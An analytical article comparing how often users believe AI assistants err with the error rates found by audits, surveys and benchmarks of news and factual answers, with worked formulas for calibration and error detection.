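# Why users' trust in AI answers differs from audited error rates

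## What is being compared

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot form an impression of how often the answers are right. Researchers, news organisations and companies estimate the same thing through audits, in which they put a fixed set of questions to an assistant, grade the answers and report the share that failed. That share is the audited error rate. The two estimates often differ, but not always in the same direction. Some users think far better of an assistant than its audit results would suggest, while others say they distrust AI answers but follow them anyway.

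*Case Studies*, from the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes a satisfied user of Google's Gemini, an American who uses it for quick rounds of headlines and depends on chatbots for news more than anyone else CNTI interviewed in the US. The interviewee finds Gemini more factual than many news sources and is reassured by being able to check its answers, but almost never does. When the interviewee asked for the latest headlines in a ZIP code, Gemini's list of recent news included the arrest of a retail theft ring. Its follow-up answer dated the arrests to early 2024. CNTI gives no date for the exchange, but the interview was one of 53 it conducted in October 2025 for *Action, Ease & Personalization*. If the exchange took place around then, the arrests were more than a year old.

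A few months earlier, journalists from 22 public broadcasters had graded answers about the news from Gemini and three other assistants. Their results appeared in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an international alliance of public broadcasters. They found at least one significant issue in 76% of Gemini's answers, about double the share for the next-worst assistant. An upgrade to Gemini is unlikely to explain the contrast, because its free version still ran the same default model in mid-October.

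The audit still does not prove the interviewee wrong. Of 675 Gemini answers, 483 had a significant sourcing fault, but only 94 had a significant factual inaccuracy. Someone who calls Gemini factual and never opens a link may be describing their own experience fairly. The broadcasters' shared questions also did not include requests for headlines in a ZIP code. To judge how mistaken this user is, we would need to know what they believe, what the journalists counted as a failure, and how often Gemini fails on the things this user asks about.

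### Three things called trust

"Trust" can mean a general attitude, a judgement about one answer, or an act, and researchers measure each of them differently.

Surveys measure users' trust. For *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (BBC and Ipsos, 2025), Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults, and just over a third said they trust AI to produce accurate summaries. That answer covers every topic and assistant at once, so it is hard to convert into an expected number of errors. Even when respondents give a percentage, it may not be an estimate of accuracy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. One respondent put their level of trust at "90-95%", which seems to be a guess at how often the answers are right. Another trusted the information 100%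 where a mistake would not matter and 70–80% where it had to be correct. Higher stakes do not make an answer less likely to be true, so this respondent was probably describing their willingness to use it.

Confidence in a particular answer is easier to measure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each participant 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. Subtracting a participant's average probability from 100% gives the share of answers that person expects to be wrong. These ratings and survey replies are both evidence of felt trust, a person's impression of how often an assistant's answers are true.

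Reliance means adopting an answer or acting on it, whatever the person says about trusting it. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants went on to answer each question themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, though the model was right only about half the time. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, look for reliance in people's agreement with incorrect chatbot answers. Agreement with a correct answer is weaker evidence of reliance, because the person may have known the answer already.

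Attitude, confidence and reliance are kinds of trust that often differ, so a measurement of one cannot substitute for a measurement of another. In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), Nick Hagar of Northwestern University says that people who get news from chatbots "know the answers they are getting are not perfect", yet they keep asking. Some participants told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify ChatGPT's output, then admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically. This behaviour can be rational, since acting on a half-believed answer is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm.

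The standard vocabulary blurs the difference between trust and reliance. Ryser and colleagues adopt the idea of calibrated trust from Lee and See's work on automation, which holds that trust should match what a system can do. But they then define "overtrust" as excessive *reliance*. A person who says they distrust a system but follows its every answer would be overtrusting under that definition, even though a survey of trust would record them as distrustful.

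### How an audit produces an error rate

Auditors choose questions, collect answers and grade them against some reference, and at each stage their decisions affect the final percentage.

The broadcasters started from the top search questions of BBC audiences, supplemented them with EBU data, and kept the 30 on which the most participating organisations had published something, without considering difficulty. The New York Times asked the AI startup Oumi to test AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a benchmark built by OpenAI, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes how NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, built 30 questions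 around propaganda. These three sets of questions are unlikely to yield the same error rate, even from the same assistant.

Collecting the answers also involves choices. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put each question into a new chat, using the free versions of the assistants with default settings. They also added a line asking the assistant to use their own organisation's sources where possible. Few ordinary users would type such a line, and it may have given the assistants another way to make sourcing errors. The results also depend partly on chance, because the same search can produce a correct AI Overview and, seconds later, an incorrect one.

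Grading takes the most judgement. In the broadcasters' audit, 271 journalists rated answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added editorial slant, and context, using the facts as they stood on the day of the answer. An answer failed if it had a significant issue under any of these headings. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Oumi used an AI system to check answers, which makes it practical to grade thousands of them but adds the checker's own mistakes. Google also objected that the benchmark contained incorrect information, which can cause a right answer to be marked wrong or a wrong answer to be marked right.

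"Error" covers different faults, sometimes within one answer. When Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, asked ChatGPT in late May 2025 who the pope was, the answer named Francis, who had died in April. That is a false claim. The same answer cited the Wikipedia page about Yle for a statement about Francis's career, which is a bad citation. Whether bad citations count as errors can greatly change the error rate. In Oumi's results for February 2026, 91% of AI Overviews were accurate, but 56% of the accurate ones linked to pages that did not fully support them. The error rate for this same set of answers is 9% if only false answers count, and about 60% if accurate answers without full support count too (56% of 91 is 51, and 51 plus 9 is 60).

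An answer can also fail by accepting a false premise. In June 2026, Russian shells hit the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. One of the 30 propaganda questions that Abu-Fadel describes was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. A reply that listed plausible military motives might contain no other false statement, but it would still leave the reader believing that Ukraine was responsible. What counts as a failure is debatable. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a Google spokesperson disputes the grading, saying that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

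AI answers can also wrongly deny something true. When asked why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, Gemini answered that this was a misconception, although two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published alongside their audit also includes refusals to answer legitimate questions and an overconfident tone among the faults an answer can have.

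### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose that the auditor and the user agree on what counts as an error. Three rates then matter. Let A be the audited error rate. Let U be the true error rate on the user's own questions, which is what the auditor would find after grading everything this person asked. Let F be the error rate the user feels, the share of answers they believe to be wrong. Then

A − F = (A − U) + (U − F)

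The equation holds for any numbers, because U cancels. It separates two reasons for a gap. The question-mix difference, A − U, arises because auditors and users ask different questions. Misjudgement, U − F, arises because users misestimate how often the assistant fails them. The numbers below are invented.

| A | U | F | Whole gap (A − F) | Question-mix difference (A − U) | Misjudgement (U − F) |
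|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8% | 3% | 32 | 27 | 5 |
| 35% | 8% | 8% | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 35% | 8% | 40% | −5 | 27 | −32 |

The user expects 3% of answers to be wrong (F), while the audit reports an error rate of 35%. Of the 32-point gap, 27 points come from differences between the audit's questions and the user's, and only 5 from the user misjudging the assistant. Those 5 points still matter, because the user expects about one bad answer in 33 and gets one in 12 or 13.

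A user who estimates an error rate of 8% is correct about the kinds of question they ask, even though their estimate is 27 points below the audit's. Telling that person to trust the assistant less would make their estimate less accurate as long as they kept asking the same kinds of question. If they started asking questions like the auditor's, 8% would be far too low.

When F is 40%, the user's estimate nearly matches the audit, even though the user thinks the assistant fails on their own questions five times as often as it actually does. The two components of the gap have opposite signs and almost cancel. A small gap between a survey and an audit is therefore weak evidence that people judge AI well.

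The split works only if A and F count the same kinds of error. For CNTI's Gemini user, A is 76% if any significant issue counts and 14% if only factual inaccuracies do (somewhat more if misquotations also count). Much of the apparent conflict could therefore come from how errors are defined, whatever the value of U. Auditors publish A, and researchers can ask people for F, but measuring U requires collecting a user's own questions and grading the answers. Nobody did that for this interviewee, so how the gap divides in their case is unknown. Any comparison that uses only a survey and an audit has the same problem, because it gives A − F, and many pairs of components add up to the same total.

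### Calibration and discrimination

F is an average, so it doesn't show which answers a person doubts. Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of confidence. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated person rates at 70% are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

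Take ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and three imaginary readers.

Ana gives each of ten answers a 70% chance of being right. Seven are right and three are wrong, so her average confidence is correct and her misjudgement is zero. But if she has time to check only three answers, she can do no better than pick them at random. Ben gives 85% to each of the seven right answers and 35% to each of the three wrong ones. His average is also 70%, so he and Ana have the same F, but he can use his ratings to pick out the three wrong answers. Chloe gives the right answers 50% and the wrong ones 10%. Her average is 38%, so she expects about six errors when there are only three. She is poorly calibrated, but she sorts right answers from wrong ones as well as Ben does.

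Steyvers and colleagues use a standard measure for each property. For calibration, they compute the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average those gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Ana scores a perfect 0. Ben's confidence is 15 points too low on his right answers and 35 points too high on his wrong ones, which gives a weighted average of 21 points. Ana does better than Ben by this measure, though her ratings are less useful.

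The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counted as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Ben and Chloe gave the right answer more confidence in all 21, so they score 1. Ana gave every answer the same confidence, so all her pairs are ties and she scores 0.5, the same as chance.

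Steyvers and colleagues also use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence in them. This differs from misjudgement, which is measured by comparing what people believe with how often the answers are wrong.

The distinction matters for any attempt to correct trust. A warning that AI makes mistakes might lower Ana's confidence from 70% to 50% on every answer. That would move her F, in this case away from the truth, without making her any better at finding the three errors.

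### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four compatible explanations for the gap between the error rates users perceive and those audits find. First, users may be unable to see the errors, since people who ask a question usually lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer. Second, users may believe fluent answers because people take ease of reading as a sign of truth, and a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one. Third, users may check only a few answers, and a biased sample of them, because they look up what surprises them and not what agrees with their existing views. Fourth, audits may use harder questions than users ask, in which case part of the gap comes from the difference in questions and would remain even if every user perfectly judged the answers they received.

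## What surveys and audits report

### Surveys of trust

One person in five worldwide trusts the news that AI chatbots give, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of the yearly Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. By comparison, 37% of people in the same data trust most news most of the time.

The 20% combines chatbot users, 44% of whom trust news from chatbots, with non-users, 17% of whom do. For those figures to average 20%, users must make up about 11% of respondents (0.11 × 44 + 0.89 × 17 ≈ 20), which is close to the 10% who use chatbots for news each week. Roughly nine in ten respondents were therefore judging a service they do not use, so their answers reflect the reputation of chatbots and very little experience with them. A single survey cannot show whether trust leads people to use chatbots or use leads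 people to trust them.

Trust also differs enough between countries that a worldwide average is a poor guide to any one of them. Chatbot use is higher where trust is higher. The Reuters Institute found this relationship considerably stronger for chatbots than for social media, perhaps because people come across news on social media by accident but have to choose to ask a chatbot for it.

Surveys report higher trust when they ask about AI answers in search results. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed six countries, and half of the people who had seen such answers said they trust them, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* surveyed 2,001 adults in Britain, of whom 42% found the summaries trustworthy and 35% did not. Part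 of the gap between 20% and 50% must come from who answered, since the lower figure includes people who never use a chatbot and the higher one excludes anyone who hasn't seen an AI answer. The subjects also differ, because the Reuters Institute asked about news, while a search summary may be about a recipe or a train station.

The BBC's audience research found that a third of UK adults trust AI summaries, but the broadcasters' own texts differ on how strongly. In the foreword to their audit, the BBC and EBU write that these people "completely trust" AI, as do almost half of those under 35. The press release, which the broadcasting trade association AIB reposted as *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, uses only the word "trust". The weaker wording is safer to use, and the difference matters because someone who completely trusts AI summaries presumably expects almost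 no errors, while someone who trusts them might expect one in ten.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, addressed the subject less directly in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half of adults use chatbots, four in ten use them to look for information, and 13% use them for news. Around three in ten said chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% said the opposite. If all of those three in ten are users, they make up about 60% of users. Most people who do not use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, though the most common major reason was lack of interest.

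The same survey also shows why general opinions about AI are a poor measure of how much people trust its answers. Four in ten adults expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expect it to do good. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting harm, yet 66% of them use chatbots, more than in any other age group. Someone can think that AI will be bad for jobs or privacy and still think that it usually answers factual questions correctly.

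### Audits of answers about the news

In the broadcasters' audit reported by the BBC and EBU, journalists graded 2,709 answers to a shared set of questions and found a significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). These add up to more than 45% because one answer can have several faults. Including minor issues, 81% of answers had at least one problem.

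Gemini raised the average considerably. Its rate was 76%, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, an AI search service. Without Gemini, the combined rate would have been about 34%.

Some questions also produced many more failures than others. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still changing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 times across the whole dataset, a rate of 0.5%.

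These results describe the assistants of mid-2025, and there is reason to think they were improving quickly. In a smaller BBC audit published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% in the BBC's portion of the international audit. The rounds differed in that the second used the free versions of the assistants, but a fall of 14 points in a few months is large. The 45% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error rate of today's assistants.

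A more recent audit gives a much lower figure for a much narrower task. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they took articles from six regional BBC News services, in six languages, and had an AI model turn them into five-option multiple-choice questions. The questions asked for specific facts, such as the host city of a round of peace talks, and the chatbots could search the web. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (12%) were wrong, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article that two of the researchers wrote for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, erred on 4.4% of the questions, and the oldest and smallest, GPT-4o-mini, erred on 31%.

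These rates changed sharply when the researchers changed the questions. When they removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points. If the same drop held for the whole fortnight, the overall error rate would be about 28%. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi (79%) than in the other languages (89–91%), mostly because the chatbots answered from English-language pages that gave different details. The largest drop came when Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in each of a set of questions about US and Canadian news, so that the question contained a falsehood. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions now scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

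The 12% and the broadcasters' 20% for inaccuracy come from different tests, so the lower figure doesn't show progress. The journalists judged whole answers to open questions. In the Stanford-led audit, a chatbot had to pick one fact out of five, and nobody graded the rest of what it wrote. BBC articles are also easy to find on the web, so the audit's questions may have been easier than ones drawn from a small local paper. But they covered more obscure details than most readers would ask about.

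### Tests built on false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audits how chatbots respond to falsehoods that are already circulating. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round uses ten false claims from the news and three prompts for each claim. One prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true, one assumes that it is, and one imitates a propagandist who wants help spreading it. NewsGuard's analysts sort the replies into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. Replies that repeat the claim with only a note of caution count as misinformation. It is disputed whether people send such prompts often enough for the results to apply to everyday use.

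NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), published in September 2025, reports the results of the company's August round. These can be compared with the June figures in a monthly report from NewsGuard (2025) and with those in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last two columns and the debunking rates for both Augusts are calculated from the other figures.

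| Round | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked | False or no response | False, as a share of replies that took a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of chatbot replies that repeated a false claim nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%, and the share that debunked one rose from 51% to 65%. Both shares rose because the chatbots stopped declining to answer, which NewsGuard attributes to their new ability to search the web. NewsGuard (2025) announced in its press release that the "average fail rate doubles". But in June and July the company had defined the fail rate as false claims plus non-responses, and by that definition it fell from 49% to 35%.

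The share of false claims is the better measure to compare with users' trust, because users may not notice a false claim, whereas they can see when a chatbot declines to answer and lose only a little time. Still, the headline gave no indication that the chatbots were also correcting more falsehoods than a year earlier.

Chance can also move these numbers a lot. The rate of false claims was 28% in June 2025, 20% in July and 35% in August. These swings more likely came from changes in the claims tested, since chatbots are unlikely to have improved and then deteriorated that much in three months. Each round has ten claims, so a single one that fools every chatbot on every prompt adds ten points to the average.

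In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The company tested the same eleven again in May, but its public announcement gives no overall rate.

Results for a single chatbot rest on even fewer replies. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude for NewsGuard in late April 2026. Excluding the propagandist's prompts, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 replies (15%) and pro-Iranian ones in 4 of 20 (20%). They present this as a decline in a chatbot that had come first in seven straight audits. The decline may be real, but 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36% (a 95% confidence interval, treating the replies as independent). In a May 2025 audit of pro-Kremlin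 claims, Claude gave false information in 3 of 45 replies, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a joint test on similar material that produced a more favourable headline result. They asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread, but did not use prompts of the kind a propagandist would write. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR's standard was fairly strict, as a reply counted as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Replies that did only some of this were labelled "muddled" and counted as failures.

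A muddled reply from Meta AI said that a report about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine Le Point, which had published no such thing. The reply did not mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation. Whether it misleads a reader depends on how far they read, and no grading scheme can determine that in advance. Claude had repeated the same story in April.

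Unlike the other audits, NPR's also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines. Chatbots left a false narrative wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above the results did so more often, and those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk the narratives most of the time. This comparison matters when deciding how much to trust a chatbot, because the alternative is rarely a perfect source. The chatbots had a 25% failure rate, but the search results were worse. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine would be "ecstatic".

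### One test, several headlines

Even when the questions, answers and grading are fixed, auditors still have to choose which number to report. One example is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It tests how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models may decline to answer, and the scoring is meant to favor declining over guessing.

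The company reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

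In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the list, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus wrong answers, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67). The remaining 9% were refusals or partial answers. A headline could accurately report any of these figures.

| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
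|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | as published | 79% |
| Everything that was not correct | 100 − 79 | 21% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 79 − 67 | 12% |
| Wrong answers, out of those either right or wrong | 12 ÷ (79 + 12) | 13% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 12 ÷ 21 | 57% |

When the model fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one about 57% of the time instead of admitting that it doesn't know. This hallucination rate is estimated from rounded figures, and the exact rate could lie anywhere between about 51% and 63%. About one in eight of the model's answers is false, but someone who reads that it has a hallucination rate of 57% will probably conclude that more than half are.

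The hallucination rate is useful, but it can rank models in a surprising order. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. Suppose a model of this kind gets only 5 of 100 questions right (the number is invented). Of the other 95, it would answer about 8 wrongly and decline or partly answer the rest. Its hallucination rate would be only about 8%, but 8 of its 13 or so outright answers would be wrong, so a person who relied on them would be misled more often than not.

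Users' trust is best compared with the 12% or 13% figures, because people estimating how often an assistant is wrong think about the answers it gives. Even these figures come from a deliberately hard test. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

### The size and direction of the gap

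Subtracting an audit percentage from a survey percentage is meaningless, because one is a share of answers and the other is a share of people. Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news they get from chatbots, and 45% of the chatbot answers that broadcasters audited had a significant issue, but the similarity is a coincidence. A real comparison requires the error rate that users expect, which a yes-or-no question about trust does not measure. Someone who expects a chatbot to be wrong 5% of the time might truthfully say that they do not trust it, because they think news should be wrong only 1% of the time.

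The size and direction of the gap between expected and audited error rates depend on the person and the audit. A non-user who expects half of all answers to be wrong is too pessimistic by most of the measures above, including the 12% error rate on same-day news, the broadcasters' 20% rate of significant inaccuracy and the quarter of replies that failed in NPR's test. A user who expects 3% of answers to be wrong is too optimistic by every measure. But if any issue counts as an error, the broadcasters' rate is 81%, and even the non-user expects too few errors.

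It is not known how many real people resemble either of these two. Since 17% of non-users and 44% of users trust chatbot news, many non-users plausibly distrust the answers more than the audits warrant, and many users plausibly distrust them too little. The surveys do not establish this, nor do they support the simpler claim that the public trusts AI too much. In their foreword, the BBC and EBU call the trust of a third of UK adults "misplaced confidence". But the survey question was about summaries of information in general, while the audit tested answers about the news, so a person who mostly asks ChatGPT to shorten long emails could be right to trust it.

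The Stanford HAI article also claims that "trust is running ahead of reliability", but the 2025 survey figures that follow are at least partly evidence against this. About half of the US adults who get news from chatbots said they had seen information there that they believed was inaccurate, so many users do notice errors, or think they do. About a third said they find it difficult to tell what is true.

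## First explanation: users cannot see the errors

People usually ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they struggle to recognise a wrong one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover in 2023. One reply described Actrapid as a painkiller. Actrapid is a brand of insulin, and taking it for pain could make a patient's blood sugar dangerously low. Most doctors would catch this error, but a patient who has just seen the name on a prescription for the first time has nothing to compare the reply with.

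If users miss errors because they ask about subjects they don't know well, a nurse should find an assistant less reliable on nursing than on tax law, even if it makes the same number of mistakes in both, and an accountant should find the reverse. Each would conclude that the assistant is weak in their own field and good at everything else.

Looking things up does not always help. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports how people did on very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had or were studying for a doctorate in the question's field chose the right answer 65% of the time. Equally skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and typically spent over half an hour on a question. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The gap is wide partly by design, since question writers earned bonuses for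 questions that specialists got right and outsiders got wrong. Choosing an answer is also a different task from finding a flaw in one. Still, there are evidently questions on which skilled people with web access can barely tell the right answer from three wrong ones, and even specialists fail about a third of the time.

This explanation is weaker for answers that users can check. Someone who asks an assistant to shorten their own email can judge the result, and some mistakes become obvious, as when code crashes or a recommended restaurant turns out to have closed. Many people who get news from chatbots also report spotting errors. How much of the gap between trust and audited error rates this explains depends on how many errors users miss and how often they doubt correct answers.

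### From noticed errors to a felt error rate

Let d be the share of wrong answers that a user recognises as wrong, and f the share of right answers that the user wrongly suspects. As before, U is the true error rate on the user's own questions. Wrong answers make up U of the total and the user notices d of them, which contributes U·d to the felt error rate. Right answers make up 1 − U and the user suspects f of them, which contributes (1 − U)·f. Adding the two gives

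F = U·d + (1 − U)·f

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, so U is 10%. An imaginary novice notices 30 of the wrong answers (d = 30%) and suspects 18 of the 900 right ones (f = 2%). The novice therefore doubts 48 answers, so F is about 5%, half the true rate. An imaginary expert notices 70 of the wrong answers (d = 70%) and suspects 27 of the right ones (f = 3%). The expert doubts 97 answers, so F is about 10%.

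The expert's average is almost exactly right, even though the expert missed three errors in ten and rejected 27 good answers. These mistakes cancel out in the average, but rejecting a good answer does not undo the harm from a missed error.

Subtracting F from U shows what produces the misjudgement:

U − F = U·(1 − d) − (1 − U)·f

This is the share of answers that are unnoticed errors, minus the share that are false alarms. Missing errors therefore makes people too trusting only if they also rarely doubt right answers. When U is 10%, right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a one-point change in f moves F nine times as much as a one-point change in d. If the novice suspected 8% of right answers instead of 2%, F would be about 10%, which is correct, even though the novice would still miss seven errors in ten. If the novice suspected 20% of right answers, F would be 21%, about twice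 the true rate.

The formula can also be written as F = f + U·(d − f), so a user's impression responds to the assistant's quality in proportion to d − f. For the original novice, d − f is 28 percentage points. If the assistant's error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the novice's F would rise only from 4.8% to 7.6%. A user who doubts right and wrong answers equally often (d = f) would have the same F with any assistant, and so could hardly tell a good one from a bad one or notice that an upgrade had made theirs better or worse.

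People can also doubt an answer partly, by giving it a probability of being correct. In that case, d is their average doubt about wrong answers and f is their average doubt about right ones. Ben, from the earlier example, gave right answers an 85% chance of being correct and wrong ones 35%, so his f is 15% and his d is 65%. With three wrong answers in ten, the formula gives his figure of 30%.

The formula leaves out the possibility that people know their own limits. A novice who has noticed errors in 3% of answers might reasonably guess that they missed others and, when asked for an overall error rate, say 10%. The formula gives the total of the doubts people form about individual answers, which may differ from the rate they report in a survey.

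### What non-experts notice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) comes close to measuring d and f in lay people. The researchers used GPT-3 to answer 150 health questions from a telemedicine site, and four physicians graded the answers. Those grades put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 online participants each read ten replies, drawn from both groups and from doctors' own replies, without knowing whether AI or a doctor had written them. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, so f was about 5% and d only about 13%. At those rates, lay readers of the full set would have doubted 8% or 9% of the AI answers, compared with the 44% that the physicians' grades put in the low-accuracy group.

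That contrast probably makes the participants seem worse at spotting errors than they were. An answer could fall into the low-accuracy group because most of the physicians had marked it "maybe", so accepting it was not always a mistake. The physicians also knew that they were grading AI answers, and other physicians who did not know the source graded the same answers significantly higher. Some of the errors that lay people missed may therefore mainly reflect the graders' dislike of AI.

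Lay people did much better with medical advice in *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 study in which 115 participants judged a chatbot's advice in 15 scenarios. When the advice was accurate, an average of 14% disagreed that it was accurate. When it was inaccurate, 42% disagreed in a scenario about chest pain, 58% in one about a rash, and 77% in the scenario with the most disagreement. Many of the rest did not accept the bad advice either. In the chest pain scenario, 31% were neutral and 27% thought the advice was accurate.

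Students are an especially good test of this explanation because they ask chatbots about things they have not yet learned. Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology and several collaborators built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 learners had an online textbook, access to search engines, a button under every reply for reporting problems, and a small bonus for using the button. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who did not. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots?*, the paper behind the article, calls the design a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups could account for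 part of that gap. The 15% is also a minimum for the chance of noticing an error, since a learner might notice one without reporting it.

Li's account of why the learners missed so many errors fits this explanation well. Some compared a reply with what they already knew, found no conflict, and saw no need to check. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner knows too little to notice a conflict.

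Engineering students produced nearly the opposite result. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions but rejected 21.1% of the right ones. They had all taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism, so they were not novices. They also knew they were judging whether each solution was correct, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be when doing homework.

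The formula uses these results to calculate the felt error rate each group would have if its d and f stayed the same and its assistant were wrong 10% or 40% of the time.

| Source | Who judged | Errors noticed (d) | Right answers suspected (f) | F if 10% are wrong | F if 40% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Lay people, health answers | 13% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| *But it sounded confident* | Study participants, medical advice | 42–77% | 14% | 16–20% | 25–39% |
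| Deutsch and Oca | Engineering students, physics solutions | 92% | 21% | 28% | 50% |

If an assistant were wrong 10% of the time, the lay people in the study by Shekar and colleagues would underestimate its error rate, and the other two groups would overestimate it. The engineering students would overestimate it the most, although they caught nearly every mistake. If the assistant were wrong 40% of the time, the engineering students would still overestimate its error rate, but the other two groups would underestimate it. The same people can therefore trust a good assistant too little and a poor one too much.

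These projections are rough because d and f probably change with the setting. Asking people "is this correct?" encourages them to doubt every answer, and people who expect half the solutions to be wrong will reject more of them. In ordinary use nobody asks the question, so both rates are probably lower. Familiarity with AI may not improve judgement either. The students who used AI more often judged fewer of the four solutions correctly, but with only four solutions and 38 students, that result could easily fail to replicate.

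### What experts notice

If missing knowledge were the whole problem, detection should rise steadily with expertise. It does rise, but unevenly.

Krichevsky and colleagues had three doctors separately judge 70 ChatGPT replies about medicines. A doctor with one year of experience found false information in 46% of them, one with four years found it in 33%, and a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years found it in 56%. The specialist found the most, as the explanation predicts, but the doctor with four years of experience found less than the one with one year.

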